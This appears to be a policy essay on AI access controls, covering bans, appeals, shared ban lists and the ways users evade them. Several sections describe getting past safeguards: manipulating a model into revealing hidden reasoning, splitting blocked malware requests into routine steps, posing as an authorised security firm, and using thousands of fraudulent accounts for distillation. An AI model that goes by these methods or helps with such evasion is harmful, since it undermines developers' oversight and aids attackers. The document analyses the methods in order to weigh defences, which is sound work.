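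OpenAI makes few commitments to users who lose access. It says it "may" notify them of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision. Under its usage policy, as quoted by the terms tracker ConductAtlas in *OpenAI · Usage Policies*, they "may have the ability to appeal". European users have stronger rights under the Digital Services Act, including an internal complaints procedure and access to outside dispute settlement. But the Act covers only some features of these products, as Anthropic notes about Claude.ai, so it may not help a programmer who loses access to a coding agent.

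There is a case for giving banned AI users fewer procedural safeguards than suspended drivers. A suspended driver has no other lawful way to drive, while someone banned from ChatGPT can use Claude or an open-weight model the same day. Developers also close millions of accounts and can't hold a hearing for each. Explaining a ban in detail would also teach attackers how to avoid detection.

These arguments don't justify giving no reason, because a company can name the rule and the approximate date of the violation without revealing how its classifier works. The breath-test rule is a good model for serious cases, since an intruder could do great damage while waiting for a hearing. The company could suspend the account at once, then have someone who played no part in the decision review it by a published deadline. It should also return prepaid credit and let the user retrieve her work, as Anthropic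 does for individual accounts.

Bans for lesser violations should expire too. A removal order lapses unless someone shows that the danger continues, but a student banned at 19 for sharing an account may still be banned at 40. The ban will harm her more if other companies can see it.

### Sharing ban lists between companies

If developers don't share ban records, a user whom OpenAI bans for preparing an extortion attack can apply to Anthropic that afternoon with no record against her. Every ban is less effective when users can switch like this. A shared list of banned users would make switching harder, and would help small developers that can't afford their own investigators.

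Other industries already share such information. American banks check applicants against ChexSystems, a database of people whose accounts other banks closed for fraud or unpaid debts. Since 2023, technology companies have used a programme called Lantern to exchange signals, such as usernames and email addresses, about accounts that break their rules against child abuse. Companies are supposed to treat a signal as a clue and investigate before they act.

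The main objection is that sharing bans also spreads mistakes. If Anthropic had passed on every ban from early 2026 and other companies had copied them automatically, at least 42,000 wrongly closed accounts could have led to bans elsewhere. Every company would then have had to process each correction. The researcher with the Samsung television might have lost access to every leading hosted model for 11 days. If a criminal used a stolen passport, its owner could end up on the list without ever having opened an account.

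Companies also prohibit different things, so a user who breaks one company's rules may be doing nothing wrong under another's. 新智元 reports that Anthropic has stopped Claude Code from cloning games, while OpenAI says it permits reverse engineering. A shared list of banned users could reveal that someone had talked about violence or suicide, and large developers could use it to shut out a competitor's staff. The most skilled attackers would probably be affected least, because they can use stolen identities or run open-weight models.

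A narrow shared list of banned users could keep most of the benefit. Companies would share only serious cases, such as extortion or planned violence, after a human reviewer had checked the evidence. Each entry would expire, and the company receiving it would make its own decision. Users would normally be told they were listed and could have errors corrected at every company at once. American law gives people similar rights to see their files and dispute errors at ChexSystems, which banks use to screen people opening accounts. For cyberattacks, companies could often share the malicious code or server addresses instead of a name, which would reveal less about the user.

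A list of banned users is useful only if companies can recognise the people on it. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar but did not recognise her when she opened a second account on its own service.

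## How people get around access controls

Opening a second account, as Van Rootselaar did, is among the simplest ways around a ban. Other people pass an identity check under a false name, use someone else's account, hide which country they are in, or disguise a request to get it past the filters. Someone who can't get past any of these controls may still turn to another company's model or an open-weight one. Most documented cases come from developers' own threat reports, which cover only the people the developers caught.

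### False and borrowed identities

Schemes that give some groups easier or cheaper access attract impostors. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited education accounts, security research programmes and startup accounts. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on all three. When OpenAI closed many accounts in November, users told 机器之心 that student accounts and accounts registered in low-price countries such as Turkey and Egypt were among the most affected.

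A real identity that its owner has lent or sold is harder to detect than an invented one. The clearest evidence concerns employers, who check remote workers much as AI developers check people applying for access. In June 2025 the US Justice Department described a scheme in which North Korean workers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. American helpers kept the company laptops in their homes so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The FBI searched 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states.

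A face match offers little protection when the person on the identity document is helping with the fraud, much as a background check can't stop a straw buyer from passing on a gun. If a security company with special access to a cyber model hired a worker through this kind of fraud, he could use that access without going through the developer's checks.

### Stolen and resold accounts

In early 2025 Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-2139, which used customers' login details to reach AI models on Microsoft's cloud service. This took little skill, because customers had left working login details where anyone could find them. The group altered what the service would do and sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft discovered this in July 2024, cancelled the group's access, seized a website under a court order, and named four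 members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Anthropic's coming ban on long-lived API keys for Defense Access should remove some of the risk from exposed login details.

Other resellers open their own accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed different customers' traffic to make misuse harder to spot. When Anthropic closed one account, the network replaced it with another.

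OpenAI now regulates intermediaries as well as users. Since 20 November, it has required businesses to get its approval before letting third parties connect directly to its models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Companies that only build a model into their own apps do not need approval. The rule gives honest resellers a reason to check their customers, but a network of fraudulent accounts was already breaking OpenAI's terms.

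### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Some customers of these resellers want to train a rival model on the answers. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. But Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and Anthropic does not sell access in China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

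| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safer wording for politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request data that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, computer vision, and reasoning and tool use by agents | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
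| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

One typical request, harmless on its own, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic recognised the pattern only because tens of thousands of variations came from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic released a new model while the MiniMax campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model.

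Bans alone don't end this trade, probably because replacing a banned account costs little relative to how much it gets used. Each account handled about 670 exchanges on average. If a replacement account costs $5 (an invented price), 24,000 of them cost $120,000, or less than a cent per exchange. If each account needed a real person's passport and selfie and the price rose to $100, the total would be $2.4 million, or 15 cents per exchange. A large AI company could still pay that, but many smaller buyers could not. Identity checks can therefore reduce evasion by making it more expensive, though a determined buyer can still get through.

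A campaign against OpenAI in July spread its requests even more thinly. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days, an average of four each. No sensible limit on individual accounts would have caught them. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July.

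These users wanted the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. OpenAI shows users only a summary of it, because the full text is valuable for training other models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the users manipulated the model into reproducing the hidden text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI closed accounts, tightened sign-up controls and fixed the fault that made this possible.

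#### Who was responsible

OpenAI attributed a core part of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, published no technical evidence. Anthropic did describe the kinds of evidence it had. In September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The six included Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

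OpenAI and Anthropic compete with these companies, and American developers face their own lawsuits over training on copyrighted work, so claims about who was responsible and how much these companies gained deserve caution. There is less reason to doubt that the fraudulent accounts existed, because several developers have reported them separately. Google, for example, disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, according to TechInformed.

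#### Countermeasures and their cost

OpenAI now looks for groups of related accounts and closes them together. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI has also trained its models to refuse to reveal their reasoning and added filters that check requests and answers.

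OpenAI tested these defences with AI attackers that adapted their tactics. Attempts to extract the reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. At these lower rates, a campaign that sends a million requests could still collect thousands of examples, though it would be harder to hide.

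Measures to stop people getting around access controls also burden honest developers. If a program shortens or edits the earlier part of a conversation, GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that followed, which can make answers slower, more expensive and sometimes worse. Anthropic introduced similar measures in October and estimated that they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic still charges for requests it blocks.

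The US agencies also advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, according to MeriTalk. This could spoil stolen training data without alerting the thief. But a customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and, unlike a customer who was refused, wouldn't know that anything was wrong or have a reason to appeal.

### Hiding the user's country

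OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, China or Iran, but people in all three countries appear to have used ChatGPT for influence operations exposed in 2026. The Russian groups used VPNs, which many people in Britain also used to get around age checks.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank based in Israel. The group's members wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and asked it to remove any signs that the author was Russian. After examining the campaign's social media posts, OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor whom the site listed as an expert, told Fortune that she had no connection with it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts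 used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank.

Most of the group's posts got few views, although its Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI banned the accounts.

In October OpenAI exposed a second Russian group, active in Latin America. It rated the operation 5 on a six-point impact scale, the highest it had given any operation it had disrupted. According to Bot Mutiny, the group claimed to have sent a forged official email telling schools in Peru to hold events that referred to a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI warned that the group also took credit for events it had nothing to do with.

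This group used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and could have written them without it. An effective location rule would therefore have done little to stop the campaign. It might even have helped the group, because the reports gave OpenAI an inside view of the campaign. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own computers, OpenAI would not have seen the reports.

The operations that probably came from China were smaller. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes one in which people wrote prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans who objected to data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI gave the operation the lowest rating for impact and found no evidence that it reached a real audience.

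A location rule gives a developer a simple reason to ban such accounts, but it is a poor test of intent. A Russian journalist who uses a VPN to avoid her own government's censors also writes in Russian and hides her location. In these cases OpenAI could point to what the accounts had posted, which is much better evidence of misuse than their users' location.

### Disguised and divided requests

A filter that blocks a whole task may allow each of its parts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language users whose direct requests for malware were blocked by ChatGPT, and who then asked it for coding help one step at a time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone", where a request to change code or translate text may or may not be innocent,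 depending on its context.

Anthropic reported a more serious case in November 2025. A group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group claimed to be a security firm doing authorised tests, and it divided the attack into small tasks that looked routine. Anthropic noticed the attack in mid-September and spent ten days working out its scale. It banned the accounts, told affected organisations and improved its detection.

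Vetting helps against false claims about who a user is, because someone who has to prove that she works for a security firm can't simply say so in a prompt. It doesn't help when a user divides a project into small tasks, because an ordinary account may be enough for each of them. To catch that, the developer has to examine stored requests together, across all the accounts that one person uses.

### Going to another provider

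Some people get around one company's access controls by using another company's tools. In 2024 OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation that it called Stop News. The operation returned a year later. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how its members also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI banned the new accounts, but it couldn't ban anyone from a competitor's service. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now shares technical clues about some campaigns with other developers.

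Criminals can also buy access to a model that someone else has prepared. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two services that sellers advertised under the name WormGPT. One passed requests to Grok, xAI's hosted model, while the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. xAI could close the first seller's account once it learned of the service, but Mistral could not cut off the second seller because it had already published Mixtral's weights.

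#### How far behind the open models are

The length of the lag depends on the test. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Two months later the AI Security Institute cited estimates of four to eight months. The most recent estimate for cyber ability is Barry's, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. A Japanese government-backed institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞.

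The evidence on biology is older and less precise. In August 2025 OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b extra training in biology to find out what a malicious user might get from it. The retrained model scored below o3, a closed model less than four months old, so open models probably lagged closed ones by at least that long. Many specialised biology tools have never been restricted. Epoch AI surveyed 375 biology tools in early 2025 and found safeguards on only about 3%.

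These lags are longer for someone with a home computer than for someone with a data centre, but not by many years. A large open model may need processors worth $200,000, but Epoch found in August 2025 that a gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from six to 12 months earlier.

Distillation may be shortening the lag. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that it helps China's developers follow the leaders even more quickly, including in cyber ability. OpenAI tested part of this by training two copies of one model on the work of a much stronger model, the first on its full reasoning and the second on the summaries that users can see. After further training, and with plenty of computing per answer, the first copy scored 36.0% on a test of exploiting known flaws and the second scored 26.2%. With much less computing per answer, the first scored 13.6%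 and the second 18.0%.

Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to protect some of the lead. The experiment does not show how much the second copy learned from the summaries, which a developer has to show if it wants to sell them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That may be true of future models, but better detection does not remove what existing models have already learned.

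#### What a delay is worth

For cybersecurity, the value of a delay depends on how fast defenders make repairs. Suppose a restricted model reveals a set of flaws, and users fix half of those remaining every h months. If an equivalent open model arrives after L months, then:

share of flaws still open = 2^(−L/h)

| Lag before an equivalent open model | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
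|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 84% |
| 6.5 months | 22% | 69% |
| 12 months | 6% | 50% |

When repairs are fast, a lag of six and a half months leaves fewer than a quarter of the flaws open to attackers. If distillation cuts the lag to three months, half are still open. When repairs are slow, as is common for industrial equipment that has to run continuously, half are still open even after a year. A developer who wants more protection from the lag may therefore do better to pay for repairs than to add another identity check.

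The formula assumes that defenders find the same flaws that attackers would later look for. If the two sides find different flaws, the delay helps defenders less. But the delay recurs with every generation of models, so as long as open weights lag behind, an attacker who depends on them always has an older tool than defenders do. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows how much one generation can matter.

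In biology there is much less to patch. A delay still postpones the danger, but it reduces the eventual harm only if someone uses the time, for example to develop vaccines or improve the checks companies make before selling synthetic DNA.

### Do gates stop only the honest?

The cases in the threat reports seem to support the view that access controls hinder honest people more than determined abusers. A reseller with 20,000 accounts can keep operating after many bans, Stop News returned after OpenAI exposed it, and the Russian operation with the highest rating came from a country that OpenAI does not serve. Meanwhile, honest people lose accounts by mistake and have to put up with countermeasures made necessary by others.

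However, these reports are a biased sample. Developers investigate and write about large or persistent operations. They have little to write about someone who asks for malware once, gets a refusal and gives up. The reports also leave out the most skilled offenders, whom nobody has caught, so they can't show how common either group is among offenders.

Some evidence suggests that many offenders are not especially capable. OpenAI wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations it exposed in October resembled those from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. In another of its cases, a scam probably run from Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent personas. But people who use AI only to save time can often manage without it, so an access control may keep them from using the model and still prevent few of their scams.

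The Californian handgun studies are more encouraging, because refused applicants went on to commit fewer gun and violent crimes than similar buyers, even though illegal guns were available. Some evidently didn't look for a substitute or didn't find one. The comparison probably overstates how well AI gates would work, since downloading a model is easier and safer than buying a gun on the street.

Developers could settle much of this by reporting data they already hold: how many people rephrase a request after a refusal, how many stop asking, and how many banned users they later find on new accounts. These figures would still miss anyone who moved to an open model. A survey of people convicted of computer crimes, like the one that asked American prisoners where they got their guns, could help fill that gap.

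If a few skilled people do most of the damage, access controls could stop most offenders and still prevent little harm. Fraud is probably not that concentrated, because thousands of small offenders commit it, so modest obstacles may be worth having. An attack on a power grid needs only one capable team, and giving the people who repair the grid a few months' head start is likely to help more against such a team than a better identity check.
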